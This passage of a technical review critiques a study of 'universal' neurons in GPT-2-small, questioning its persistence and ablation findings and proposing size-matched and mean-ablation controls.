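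The choice of rule therefore explains little of the difference from the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for GPT-2-small. The smaller sample may have contributed, since neurons that rarely activate can match by chance. Tokens with extreme activations are another possible cause, because the paper doesn't mention excluding newlines or the marker that opens each passage. Repeating the calculation with and without these tokens would be an easy way to test this.

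It is also unclear which model or models served as the reference. The method section names model a as the reference, but a figure caption refers to several reference models, and another passage mentions averages over five models.

#### How long neurons stay universal

The researchers also measured persistence, the share of universal neurons at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. It was above 80% overall and above 90% in the last two layers (10 and 11), but lower in the middle layers. If universal status were random at each checkpoint, persistence would be about 5 or 6%.

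Turnover could still be considerable. About 2,050 neurons were universal at 200,000 steps. If 80% of them remained universal over the next 100,000 steps, about 410 stopped being universal and about 465 others became universal, although the total grew by only 55.

Much of this turnover may be due to small changes near the threshold. At 300,000 steps, 58% of universal neurons had an excess between 0.5 and 0.6. Some neurons may also cross the threshold because of the random matrix. About 650 neurons are within 0.02 of the threshold, and in the example with 100 directions, a baseline can vary by about that much from one rotation to the next. Besides averaging over rotations, the researchers could count a universal neuron as lost only when its excess falls below 0.4.

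High persistence may not be specific to universal neurons, because most neurons might change little this late in training. To test this, one could correlate each neuron's activations at 200,000 steps with its own activations at 300,000 and compare universal neurons with the rest. One could also check whether universal neurons keep the same counterparts, which the study's definition of persistence doesn't require.

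#### Removing 95% of the neurons

The study's most surprising result comes from ablation, in which the researchers set neurons' outputs to zero in a trained model and measured the effect on its loss and predicted probabilities. They measured the change in probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they differ more.

Removing all the universal neurons had a large effect, while removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly produced "minimal change" at every checkpoint and in every model. When the researchers repeated the test one layer at a time, universal neurons again mattered more, especially in the first layer.

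If this is right, GPT-2-small could do almost as well with an average of 175 neurons per MLP layer as with 3,072. The MLP layers contain about two thirds of the weights in the model's transformer layers, so nearly all of those weights would be useless, which is hard to believe. In the translation models of Bau and colleagues, removing even the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons lowered BLEU scores by 2 to 3 points.

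Setting neurons to zero should also disrupt the model more for many non-universal neurons than for universal ones. A GELU neuron whose input follows a standard normal distribution has an average output of 0.28. Zeroing it removes both the neuron's signal and this constant, which later layers may depend on. Universal neurons mostly have negative inputs and near-zero outputs, so zeroing them changes little on most tokens. Fixing each neuron at its average activation, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama, would make the comparison fairer.

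When a component is removed, other parts of the model can compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component is unimportant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds that this compensation is imperfect and noisy. It attributes up to about 30% of the repair of direct effects to LayerNorm, whose scaling changes when a component is missing. But compensation probably doesn't explain this result, because removing 95% of the neurons would also remove most of those that could compensate.

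More likely, the experiment removed fewer neurons than the description implies. The method section calls the non-universal neurons a "control", which could mean a sample of them, although the results refer to all of them. A mistake in the code could also have left most of them active. Counting the activations that the code sets to zero would settle this.

If the control was a sample about the size of the universal set, the result is much easier to believe, but it says nothing about removing 95% of the network. If the control really included all the non-universal neurons, the experiment still needs a size-matched comparison to show how much universal neurons matter for their number:

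1. For each universal neuron, pick a random non-universal neuron from the same layer. This prevents the large effects in the first layer from distorting the comparison.
2. Remove the chosen neurons and measure the change in loss and KL divergence.
3. Repeat this with 999 random sets and calculate a Monte Carlo p-value for the effect of removing the universal neurons.
4. Run the test again with neurons that also contribute similar amounts to the residual stream, measured by the standard deviation of their activation times the length of their output weight vector.

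The last step matters because universal neurons tend to have large weights. Without it, the test might find them more important than other neurons simply because they write more to the residual stream.

Testing whether the universal neurons are nearly sufficient on their own requires the opposite experiment, which keeps only the 2,105 universal neurons active, then only 2,105 randomly chosen non-universal neurons from the same layers. If the study's claim is right, the model should work almost normally with the universal neurons and much worse with the random ones.
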